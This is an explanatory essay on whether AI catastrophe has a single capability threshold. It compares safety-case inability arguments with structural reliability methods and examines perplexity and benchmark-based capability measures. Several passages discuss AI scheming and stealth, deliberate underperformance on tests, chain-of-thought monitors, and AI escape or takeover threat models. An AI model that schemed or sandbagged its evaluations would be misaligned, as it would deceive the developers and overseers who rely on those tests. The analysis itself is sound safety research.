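# Is there a well-defined capability threshold for AI catastrophe?

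## What does it mean to say an AI is below the threshold for catastrophe?

In AI safety, a capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which a specified severe harm is thought to become possible, or at which a developer must add safeguards. Such harms include an engineered pandemic, an attack that disables power and water plants, or an AI system that escapes its makers' control. Leading AI companies use these thresholds to decide whether to release a model and how closely to guard it. At a government summit in South Korea in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards.

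Behind many of these decisions lies a short argument:

1. The system has capability C.
2. Causing the catastrophe takes a capability of at least T.
3. C is less than T, by some margin.
4. So the system cannot cause the catastrophe, and in that respect it is safe.

Engineers reason about beams in the same way. They keep the working load well below the failure load, the load at which the beam breaks, and the difference between the two is the safety margin. This works because load is a scalar, a single number, so it is always clear which of two loads is greater. The AI argument has the same structure. Its conclusion follows if C and T are values of one quantity and T stays fixed long enough to compare them, so any doubt must be about the premises.

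### The inability argument

Developers relied on this reasoning before Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) gave it its name and standard form in *Safety Cases*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Nuclear power, aviation and the railways have used them for decades. *Safety Cases* sorts the possible arguments for an advanced AI system into four families, which it explains with the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security firm vouches for its safety (deference).

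The infant is the C-below-T argument. In an inability argument the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed and plenty of computing power to hand. The claim covers the people who use the system as well as the system itself. Clymer and colleagues break it into six steps:

1. A red team (a group of testers who play the attacker) works out strategies by which users or the AI itself could bring about the catastrophe.
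2. The red team designs proxy tasks, which are harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work. A system that fails the proxy tasks should also be unable to carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at those very tasks.
4. Fine-tuning of this kind reliably brings out what the system can do, so a failure is a real failure and not a hidden ability.
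5. The system will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and AI systems it has to anticipate.

No step contains a number for T, the level needed for catastrophe. The red team sets it implicitly by listing strategies and choosing proxy tasks, so if the tasks are wrong, the developer has T in the wrong place. Clymer and colleagues suggest a set of questions on weapons development, with a pass mark of 50 percent, as a proxy for a chatbot helping terrorists make a biological weapon. Their example for an AI that acquires power by earning money and copying itself across the internet is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. These tasks were illustrations, and both are easy by the standards of late 2026.

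The margin is needed because the last two steps are hard to establish. Red teams miss things, and they will rarely find the best scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools or repeated attempts. Better scaffolding has considerably raised what models can do. So the developer should show that the system is far from the dangerous capability, and should ideally measure that capability on a continuous scale to track the distance. Clymer and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly difficult tasks that ends with an autonomous cyberattack. The margin is the gap in difficulty between the attack and the hardest task the system can do. Their example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, though even there they find it hard to rule out that later modifications could make it dangerous.

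They rate arguments from dangerous-capability tests as strong on practicality and on the confidence they can give, but weak on scalability. These arguments work only while the AI lacks the dangerous capabilities, and an AI able to do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of them already.

### Where developers use it

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in an outline safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. The goal is to show that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million a year. To support this claim, the developer argues that the model crosses none of the listed capability "red lines". The margin is a buffer that allows for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and for further training after the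 original run. Once progress has used up the buffer, the developer must write a new case.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out the cyber version in more detail. They begin from risk models, each made up of a threat actor, a means of harm and a target: a technical non-expert, say, who uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then tests the easiest of these, on the reasoning that a system which cannot help with the most basic attacks is unlikely to be a worry elsewhere. Put in terms of T, if each pathway *i* to the harm takes capability *T<sub>i</sub>*, the threshold is the lowest of them:

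$$T = \min(T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n)$$

The formula holds only for the pathways on the list. Goemans and colleagues accept that nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, and they rely on monitoring after release to detect them.

Google DeepMind has published a full inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

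Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that if progress continued, systems would eventually cross the dangerous thresholds, and developers would then have to argue from safeguards or the system's good behaviour instead of from inability. Part of that shift has happened. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked case for a coding agent that still has an "inability leg", which is expected to be removed from any future version. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities is only one of eight about the danger from misaligned models. Others concern the models' dispositions and measures that would limit the damage. The capability claim may still be the most important. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic,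 Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

### What a threshold looks like on paper

Thresholds are usually part of an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six such capabilities and called them tripwires. He looked for capabilities that carried, among other things, a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.

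His tripwire for basic chemical and biological weapons is an AI that can advise someone "with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money" as well as a human expert could. The advice must give this person "a substantial chance of succeeding in an attempt to produce and release" a weapon that could plausibly be catastrophic. One of his cyber tripwires is an AI capable of "increasing a moderately resourced state program's technical cyber operations capabilities" to the level of the top intelligence services.

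Each of these tripwires includes a skill, but also much more. The weapons tripwire specifies the actor's education and budget, and that the actor would have a fair chance of success. If the actor were a trained virologist instead, a weaker model might be enough. The chance of success also depends on factors outside the model, such as whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check what their customers order. Karnofsky acknowledges that "No AI risk is only about AI", and he means the tripwires to apply to the world as it is. A beam's failure load also assumes a way of loading the beam, but its specification wouldn't normally include the education of the person loading it.

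### Compute, capability and risk

"Threshold" can refer to three kinds of limit. A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> operations above which the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. A capability threshold is a limit on what the system can do, as in Karnofsky's list. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

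Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, rank compute, capability and risk by how close they come to what people care about, and find that the closer measures are harder to estimate. Anyone with the training records can work out the compute, but it is a poor guide to danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data and new model designs can raise capability with no extra compute. Risk is what people care about directly, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. Capability sits between the two on both counts, which is a large part of why companies settled on it.

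### Three questions about T

Disputes over thresholds often run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether T exists as a single quantity. That would require a scale of capability with a point below which no system could cause the harm, whatever its mix of skills and wherever people used it. Better tests alone would not settle whether such a point exists. DeepMind's case already departs slightly from the idea of a single quantity, since T in that case is a pair of capabilities and a model is safe if it lacks either.

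T may have a definite value that no one knows, just as a beam has a failure load even if no one has tested it. Buhl and colleagues call justifying the chosen thresholds a core challenge for inability arguments, and Karnofsky describes the companies' thresholds as educated guesses, to be refined over time. The support for a threshold can be thin. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers found DeepMind had not established that an AI would need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm. The main support was a short passage saying that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The reviewers' counterexample was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update from a security firm crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The update went through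 a privileged channel, and the ordinary controls failed even though no one was hiding anything. Because this was an accident, it does not show that a hostile AI could do the same at will, but it does count against the idea that severe harm takes exceptional stealth.

T might still be a useful rule even if nothing in the world corresponds to it exactly. Driving doesn't turn from safe to deadly at any particular speed, but a speed limit is still worth having because it is easy to check, people can plan around it, and it requires them to act before a crash. Koessler and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds, which are better in principle, to help set them. However, a capability threshold can fail to match the danger it stands for. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's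 Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

A developer can have good reason to keep a threshold as a rule without being justified in treating the distance below it as a safety margin, like the spare strength an engineer builds into a beam. Treating it as a margin requires the threshold, T, to be a real quantity, and there are four difficulties with assuming that it is. Capability may have many dimensions, so that no single number can show which of two systems is more capable. What a model can do changes with the tools and scaffolding around it. The level of capability needed for a given harm depends on the defenders and on the state of the world. And a system or its user may be able to compensate for weakness in one skill with strength in another.

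## Is a physical failure load itself a single fixed number?

Structural engineers rarely know a structure's failure load as a single number. The structure's strength and the load on it are both uncertain, and because many structures fail under combinations of loads, no single load marks their limit. Engineers can still say how far a structure is from failing, but their method relies on conditions that an AI developer would also have to meet before treating the distance below a threshold as a safety margin.

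### Load, resistance and the chance of failure

Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005), in *Structural Reliability Methods*, start from an imaginary case in which the engineer knows everything. The engineer fixes the arrangement of the loads and varies only the load parameter, which scales all the loads up or down together. The ultimate load is the value of this parameter at which the structure is about to fail. An engineer who knew both the ultimate load and the largest load that would ever occur could build the structure just strong enough. Real engineers add a safety margin because they are unsure of both.

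The standard model describes this doubt with two random quantities. S is the load, and R is the resistance, meaning the load the structure can bear. The structure fails when S exceeds R. Ditlevsen and Madsen's simplest example is a rope holding up a weight, where R is the strength of the rope and S is the weight. Ropes of the same make vary, and the weight may be heavier than expected, so R and S each have a distribution, a spread of more and less likely values. Failure happens where the two distributions overlap and a heavy weight can meet a weak rope. If R and S are independent, the probability of failure is

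$$P_f = P(S > R) = \int_0^\infty F_R(s)\, f_S(s)\, ds$$

Here f<sub>S</sub>(s) describes how likely the load is to be close to s, and F<sub>R</sub>(s) is the probability that the resistance is no greater than s. The integral multiplies the two for every possible load and adds up the results. Haukaas warns in *The Basic Reliability Problem* that the overlapping area on a graph of the two curves is not the probability of failure.

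Engineers often summarise the result in a reliability index, β, which is the mean of R − S divided by its standard deviation:

$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_R\sigma_S + \sigma_S^2}}$$

The μs are the means, the σs the standard deviations, and ρ the correlation between load and resistance. The index is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. If R and S follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, an index of 3 means a failure probability of about 1 in 740, and an index of 4 about 1 in 32,000. A gap of ten units between resistance and load may therefore be ample or dangerously small, depending on how uncertain the two are.

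The index β accounts for uncertainty, so it can rise even when the estimated strength falls. In an example from Ditlevsen and Madsen, a concrete mix has an average strength of 2,295 newtons per square centimetre, with a standard deviation of 178. Engineers design a short pillar to carry 1,583, which is four standard deviations below the average, so β is 4. They later doubt the pillar, squeeze it slightly to test it, and predict from its response a strength of 1,908, about 17 percent below the average for the mix. But the test also cuts the standard deviation by about 60 percent, so β rises to 4.67 and the engineers have more reason to trust the pillar than before.

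The test did not change the pillar's actual strength. Its failure load can be definite even though the margin that engineers report depends on what they know. This is why Ditlevsen and Madsen deny that a reliability measure describes only a physical property of the structure. Similarly, the distance below T that a developer reports might mostly reflect how little the developer knows.

### When more than one load matters

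The rope has one load and one strength. If the hook above it might also break, the two together are only as strong as the weaker part, so their strength is still a single number. Goemans and colleagues' cyber template relies on the same minimum when it tests only the easiest route to harm.

A column in a building is harder to describe. The weight above compresses it, while wind, earthquakes and off-centre loads bend it, and both use up its strength. For steel columns, American engineers use a rule that can be written, for bending in one direction, as

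$$p + \tfrac{8}{9}\,m \le 1$$

where p is the compression as a share of what the column could take with no bending, and m is the bending as a share of what it could take with no compression. (The rule changes when p is below 0.2.) Under compression alone, the column reaches its limit at p = 1. If every increase in p brings an equal increase in m, it reaches the limit at p = 0.53. If m rises three times as fast as p, the limit comes at p = 0.27. It is the same column each time, and how much weight it can carry depends on how much bending comes with the weight.

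The boundary between safe and unsafe combinations of loads is a threshold surface, which engineers call a limit-state surface. With two loads, it is a line on a graph. A column inside the line has spare strength, which can be measured in several ways. For a column at p = 0.4 and m = 0.3, compression alone could rise by 83 percent before the column reached the line, bending alone by 125 percent, or both together, in proportion, by 50 percent.

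*Reliability-based assessment of reinforced concrete columns under eccentric loads* (Shahraki and Reyhani, 2024) describes the same three options for concrete columns: define the limit by the compression, by the bending, or by a straight path outwards from the unloaded state. It cites earlier work showing that a column's computed safety depends on the choice. The straight path works well when the column carries only gravity loads, because compression and bending then grow in a fixed proportion and the path crosses the boundary at one point, which gives a single failure load. In an earthquake the proportion varies at random, and Shahraki and Reyhani warn that assuming a fixed one can produce significant errors. They calculate the reliability for each proportion and weight the results by how likely each proportion is.

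Extra load can sometimes make a column safer. When bending dominates, it pulls on the steel on one side of a concrete column, and some extra weight from above offsets the pull. Because a lighter column may be in more danger, the design code in Shahraki and Reyhani's study includes a check that combines an earthquake with only 90 percent of the building's own weight. The order of loading can matter as well. Spacone (1996), in *A New Look at Reliability of Reinforced Concrete Columns*, simulated columns under loads applied together and one after another, and found that the loading path and the correlation between the loads could substantially affect reliability.

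Engineers also have to choose what counts as failure. Ditlevsen and Madsen use the word for whatever behaviour the engineer wants to avoid. Their rope can fail by snapping or by stretching too far, and the stretch depends on the rope's length, thickness and stiffness as well as on the weight. They say that for some problems, especially in soil mechanics, no single number clearly expresses the resistance.

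A physical failure load is a single number only after someone has specified the type of failure and the way of loading, much as the critical mass of a nuclear material depends on its shape and surroundings. It still isn't arbitrary, because the column's threshold surface is a property of the column that engineers can find by experiment. If AI catastrophe has a threshold, it too may be a surface, so the absence of a single T would not show that there is no boundary.

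### One failure condition, three distances

Even where everyone agrees on the boundary, the measured distance to it depends on how it is calculated. Engineers used to measure safety by the safety factor, the ratio R/S of resistance to load effect, which must be greater than 1. Ditlevsen and Madsen point out that R³/S³ would test for failure just as well but give a different factor. They also describe a concrete beam under compression and bending, where the engineer can calculate the bending about any axis. Depending on the axis chosen, the safety factor of the same safe beam can have any value above 1. The factor is the same for every axis only at the point of failure, where it equals 1.

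The reliability index had a similar fault, which engineers call the invariance problem. Haukaas (2024), in *Invariance Problem*, illustrates it with a resistance whose mean is 30 and standard deviation 5, and a load whose mean is 20 and standard deviation 10. The correlation between them is 0.5. Failure occurs when R falls to S, and there are several ways to write that condition. R − S, ln(R/S) and 1 − S/R are all positive when the structure is safe and zero when it is about to fail. For each formula, the older method divides its value at the means by its approximate standard deviation:

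| Formula | Value at the means | Approximate standard deviation | Index | Failure probability the index implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R − S | 10 | 8.66 | 1.15 | 12% |
| ln(R/S) | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.92 | 18% |
| 1 − S/R | 0.333 | 0.294 | 1.13 | 13% |

The last column assumes normal distributions. The structure is the same in every row, yet one formula makes failure look one and a half times as likely as another does.

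Haukaas (2024), in *FOSM & FORM*, attributes the discrepancy to where the method makes its approximation. To estimate a standard deviation, it replaces the curved formula with a straight one that matches it at the means, R = 30 and S = 20. That point is well inside the safe region, and the straight formula no longer matches the curved one at the failure boundary. With R at 30, the structure fails when S reaches 30, but the straightened version of ln(R/S) puts failure at about 28. A better approximation would not remove the discrepancy in every case. Ditlevsen and Madsen show that cubing the failure formula cuts the index to a third of its value, even when the uncertainties are so small that the straight version is almost exact.

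Hasofer and Lind (1974), in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format*, removed the discrepancy by measuring the distance to the failure surface itself. Their approach first rewrites the uncertain quantities in terms of new ones that are uncorrelated, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For Haukaas's numbers this gives

$$R = 30 + 5Y_1, \qquad S = 20 + 5Y_1 + 8.66\,Y_2$$

The average case is now the point where Y<sub>1</sub> and Y<sub>2</sub> are both zero. The structure fails when R = S. The 5Y<sub>1</sub> terms cancel, which leaves 10 = 8.66Y<sub>2</sub>, or Y<sub>2</sub> = 1.15. On a graph this is a straight line whose shortest distance from the average case is 1.15. All three formulas are zero on exactly this line. The calculation uses only the line, so all three now give the same index, however an engineer writes the condition.

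The new index measures only the distance to the nearest point of failure and ignores the shape of the rest of the failure surface. Suppose failure lies 3 standard deviations away in every direction. With one uncertain quantity, the probability of failure is about 0.3 percent. With ten independent quantities it is about 53 percent, because smaller deviations in several quantities can combine to reach the same distance. Ditlevsen and Madsen show that for any fixed distance, the probability of staying within the safe region falls to zero as the number of quantities grows, and they define a more general index from the probability of the whole safe region. If dangerous capability has many dimensions, a comfortable distance on each one could still leave a poor margin overall.

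To make these repairs, engineers needed an agreed boundary and a known spread for each uncertain quantity. A developer who reports that a model is some distance below a red line on proxy tasks usually has neither.

### What a valid comparison needs

In the C-below-T argument, capability corresponds to the load and T to the structure's resistance. The structure is the world, including its hospitals, power grids, security teams and governments. Developers' tests examine the load, which is the AI's capability, but not the structure that has to withstand it.

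A rope's strength (R) and the weight on it (S) are both forces, so it makes sense to calculate R − S or say that one is greater. AI capability and the requirement for a catastrophe have no obvious common unit. A model's capability is measured by test scores, while an attack requires someone to complete certain tasks against opposition. Clymer and colleagues' series of increasingly difficult tasks attempts to supply a common unit by placing the model and the attack on one scale of difficulty. Unlike the shared unit for ropes, such a scale can't be taken for granted, and whether it exists is a question for evidence.

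The column example shows why engineers must also specify the conditions of loading. A design code lists combinations of loads, and a column must be able to survive all of them. AI developers can specify some conditions too, as Karnofsky did when he specified the user in his tripwires. The difficulty is keeping actual use within those conditions. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict who uses it and for what, but it gives up most of that control when it publishes the model for anyone to download.

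Engineers learn how strong things are largely by breaking them. The prediction about the concrete pillar was possible only because engineers had already crushed many test cylinders made to the same recipe. They had recorded how each cylinder responded to slight squeezing and the load at which it failed, so they could use the first measurement to estimate the second. In an inability argument, proxy tasks are supposed to serve the same purpose as the slight squeezing. But nobody has the equivalent of the crushed cylinders, which would be a set of cases in which models with known scores did or did not cause a catastrophe. People can test parts of the world's defences, such as a copy of a company's network, but they can't test the whole to destruction and start again with another.

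In engineering, experience of ordinary use partly makes up for missing tests. Ditlevsen and Madsen explain that the first building codes formalised the craft rules of master builders. When committees later revised a code, they checked that it still gave roughly the same dimensions for typical structures. The profession learned from public reaction to collapses when it had been too daring, and the cost of materials discouraged it from being too cautious. Engineers also standardised their tests, because strength results from different methods are not comparable. AI developers have had a few years of experience, with models that change every few months, and they have no record of actual and near catastrophes from which to calibrate a safety margin.

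Finally, the beam does not adapt to the engineer. Steel can rust and concrete can crack, but a beam doesn't hold up better during an inspection than on an ordinary day, and wind isn't aimed at the weakest joint. Human attackers do look for weaknesses, and an AI system with aims of its own might too. It could also do badly in a test on purpose. Defenders adapt as well, to make attacks harder. AI fails this condition more plainly than the others, because the load can respond to the measurement. An engineer who overestimates a load wastes some steel, but a developer who underestimates a model because it deliberately underperformed has made the mistake the safety margin was supposed to prevent.

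### What AI writers mean by the comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses "failure under load" as one of several names for a problem he also calls the "first critical try". In his version, the structure is the set of methods that keep an AI safe, and the load is an AI that could kill the people studying it. Researchers can test their methods only where they would survive a failure, but the methods then have to work on an AI where a failure would kill them. In his illustration, which uses guessed numbers, two dozen things change between the two situations. Researchers notice early signs of twelve and think of six more in advance, which leaves six surprises. If those surprises break a third of the safety methods, he concludes, everyone dies.

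The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris agrees that it would be foolish to assume AIs will keep behaving well once they can seize power. But he thinks that calling a method untested under some condition proves little until someone explains what is special about that condition. He doubts that machine learning produces so many abrupt changes at once. He also thinks Yudkowsky conflates different capabilities. AIs might start wanting to harm people long before they surpass people at everything, and researchers could then study the problem while they can still catch it.

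Another objection is that two thirds of the methods might be enough. A chain breaks when any link breaks, while a platform on several sturdy posts may fall only when all of them give way. If three safety methods each have a two-thirds chance of holding, and they fail independently, then a system that needs all three holds 30 percent of the time, and a system that needs only one holds 96 percent of the time. Yudkowsky's conclusion fits a system that needs every method, while his critics have in mind one that needs only one. The critics also need the failures to be independent, which is doubtful if one capable AI is working against all three methods. Neither side's argument requires a single threshold T. They disagree about how far evidence from survivable tests carries over to the case that matters.

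In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, also at MIRI, compare the consequences of failure in AI and in bridge building. They observe that a construction project may end in a deadly collapse, but even the worst collapse will not kill a billion people, and the builders can estimate the limits of both success and failure. They argue that frontier AI developers do not know what limits they are working within, and that some of those developers speak of human extinction as a possibility. They add that mature industries hold themselves to higher standards even though the systems they assess cannot subvert the assessment.

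A bridge would have a failure load whether its collapse killed ten people or a billion, so this argument affects how large the margin should be, not whether T exists. Ditlevsen and Madsen describe choosing a reliability level as balancing the loss from failure against the cost of a stronger structure, with stricter requirements where the consequences are more serious. Without at least a rough upper limit on the loss, an engineer who knew the exact distance to failure still could not tell whether it was enough.

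## Can one number stand for how capable an AI system is?

The C-below-T argument works only if a single number can measure AI capability. A developer could then rank all systems from least to most capable, and if one were too weak to cause a given harm, every system ranked below it would be too. But if capability has several dimensions, one system may be better at mathematics and another at breaking into computers, so "below the threshold" means little unless someone specifies which capability they mean.

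Many researchers think one number comes close to capturing how capable an AI system is. They point to the way developers build language models, and note that a model that does well on one test usually does well on others.

### Prediction as a measure of intelligence

Developers begin by pretraining a model, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text. Further training then turns this base model into a useful product. Perplexity measures how well the base model predicts text that it did not see in training. Researchers usually report its logarithm. For a text of N tokens, the log-perplexity is

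$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was certain of every token, and always right, would have a log-perplexity of 0. Lower values mean better predictions.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this quantity as a common measure of AI progress and published the company's own figures. The middle column below converts each figure into the probability the model typically gave to the correct token (the geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms).

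| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
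| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, of a kind he cannot yet name |

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between the first ChatGPT and the model that began solving open problems. Pachocki's explanation is that pretraining creates most of a model's ability, and that later techniques such as prompting and reinforcement learning draw it out. Prediction might demand so much ability because a model has to follow a proof to predict its last line, and has to work out what a program does to predict its output. If one process produces all these abilities, a measure of how well that process has gone could stand for them all.

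Perplexity also stays useful for longer than a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions or tasks. By about the time of GPT-4, models had mastered most of the benchmarks from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era, so developers had to keep writing new ones. Pachocki expects perplexity to stay informative even if AI systems take over the research. He thinks these systems could produce a great many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

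OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He did not give a number for the limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also does not specify the milestone, how it would be measured or who would verify it.

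By the end of the month OpenAI had endorsed the idea as a company, calling perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds. Microsoft then announced that its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement, by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, is quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Microsoft had used OpenAI's test text, with permission, and the same method of splitting text into tokens, so the two companies' models were on one scale, as the C-below-T argument requires.

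### Benchmark scores rise together

Perplexity describes the base model. Benchmarks examine the finished system, and their results also support the scalar view.

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he explained the pattern with a general factor, *g*. Researchers now look for a similar factor in AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. A common technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then finds further sums that account for what remains.

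Early results conflicted. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one that year. The blog links the conflict to unmet preconditions of the method, including a set of tests broad enough to cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists spent decades assembling such a set for people. In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one component captured most of the variation between language models and three captured nearly all of it.

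Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, repeated the exercise with a larger collection of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The first component accounted for about half the variance. It gave every benchmark a positive weight of similar size, such as 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions, 0.29 for a coding test and 0.23 for a test of fixing real software bugs. Epoch AI therefore reads it as general capability. It also compared the other components with those of random data of the same shape. One was borderline statistically significant, and the rest looked like noise.

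The borderline component gave positive weight to tests in which a model works as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all from Anthropic's Claude family, which is why the title includes "Claudiness".

Benchmarks of quite different kinds also agree on how to rank models. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, against 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. On the strength of this agreement Epoch built a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which links a model's capability to its expected score on each benchmark by an S-shaped curve. In symbols, the expected score of model *i* on benchmark *j* is

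$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j (C_i - D_j)}}$$

where C<sub>i</sub> is the model's capability, D<sub>j</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty and a<sub>j</sub> is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50 percent. The fitting procedure estimates capability and difficulty together, from models that have taken overlapping sets of tests. Epoch AI chose the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, has a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150, and there is no maximum.

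The index provides the kind of C the argument needs, because it measures a model's capability and a task's difficulty in the same unit. If a dangerous task behaved like another benchmark, a developer could estimate its D and calculate how far a model's C was from it.

### Why a common factor need not decide whether a harm is possible

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to the correlations between abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that the term does not refer to how many abilities someone has. The correlations can arise in more than one way.

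Among children aged four to fourteen, vocabulary, height and running speed all rise together. A principal component analysis would find one large component and give all three a positive weight. That result would not show that a single underlying ability produces both vocabulary and speed, or that the twelve-year-old with the largest vocabulary runs fastest.

Epoch AI makes a similar point about models by describing two possible worlds in which benchmark results look roughly the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, and all a developer can do is increase it. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together in that world because customers want all of these abilities, so developers improve them all.

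AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. Early language models overtook specialised programs on many language tasks just by learning to predict text from the web. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models of the time were not also exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on industry-specific training data might be stronger evidence, although such training may also generalise well.

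In the deep world, a developer who limits a model's general capability also limits its dangerous abilities. In the contingent world this might not work, because a developer could train a model intensively in virology without raising its general score much.

The correlations also come from comparing models of very different ages. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks. Safety decisions usually concern the newest models, which are close to one another in general capability. Within such a group, as among the twelve-year-olds, the common factor explains less of the variation in scores and particular strengths explain more. Missing data may also make capabilities look more unified than they are. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, and Epoch's component analysis filled in missing scores from the results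 of similar models.

Even the published correlation allows many exceptions. If scores on two benchmarks follow bell-shaped distributions with a correlation of 0.68, a model one standard deviation below average on the first has about a one in six chance of being above average on the second. A correlation of that size is good enough for predicting roughly how a model will do, but it is weak support for saying that a model cannot do something.

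The same point can be put in terms of a threshold. Suppose the ability *a* that a particular attack requires depends partly on general capability *g* and partly on something specific to the model, *u*:

$$a = \lambda g + u$$

Here λ is how strongly the ability rises with general capability. If the attack takes an ability of at least *a\**, a model can carry it out when

$$g \ge \frac{a^* - u}{\lambda}$$

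The right-hand side contains *u*, so each model has its own threshold on the general scale. With λ = 1 and *a\** = 160, a model with *u* = +8 can manage the attack at a general capability of 152, while a model with *u* = −8 needs 168. A single threshold on *g* would be accurate only if *u* were always small. Component analyses of benchmarks cannot show whether *u* is small, because it concerns a dangerous task that the benchmarks may not resemble. To find out, developers have to test models on that task or a close substitute.

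Specialised models are the extreme case. Epoch AI says they may score low on its index despite being very capable within their domain. A model built only to design proteins would do badly at coding and general knowledge, and its score would not indicate what it could contribute to a biological weapon.

### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses in his proposal. The most important for the idea that one number can measure capability is that it doesn't account for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This does not lower perplexity, yet he says it leads to "a drastic increase in capabilities". Two systems can therefore have the same log-perplexity and very different abilities.

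Mowshowitz observes, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on Pachocki's graph, although almost three years separate them. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and from training after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A limit on log-perplexity set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed, or nearly allowed, GPT-5.2 as well.

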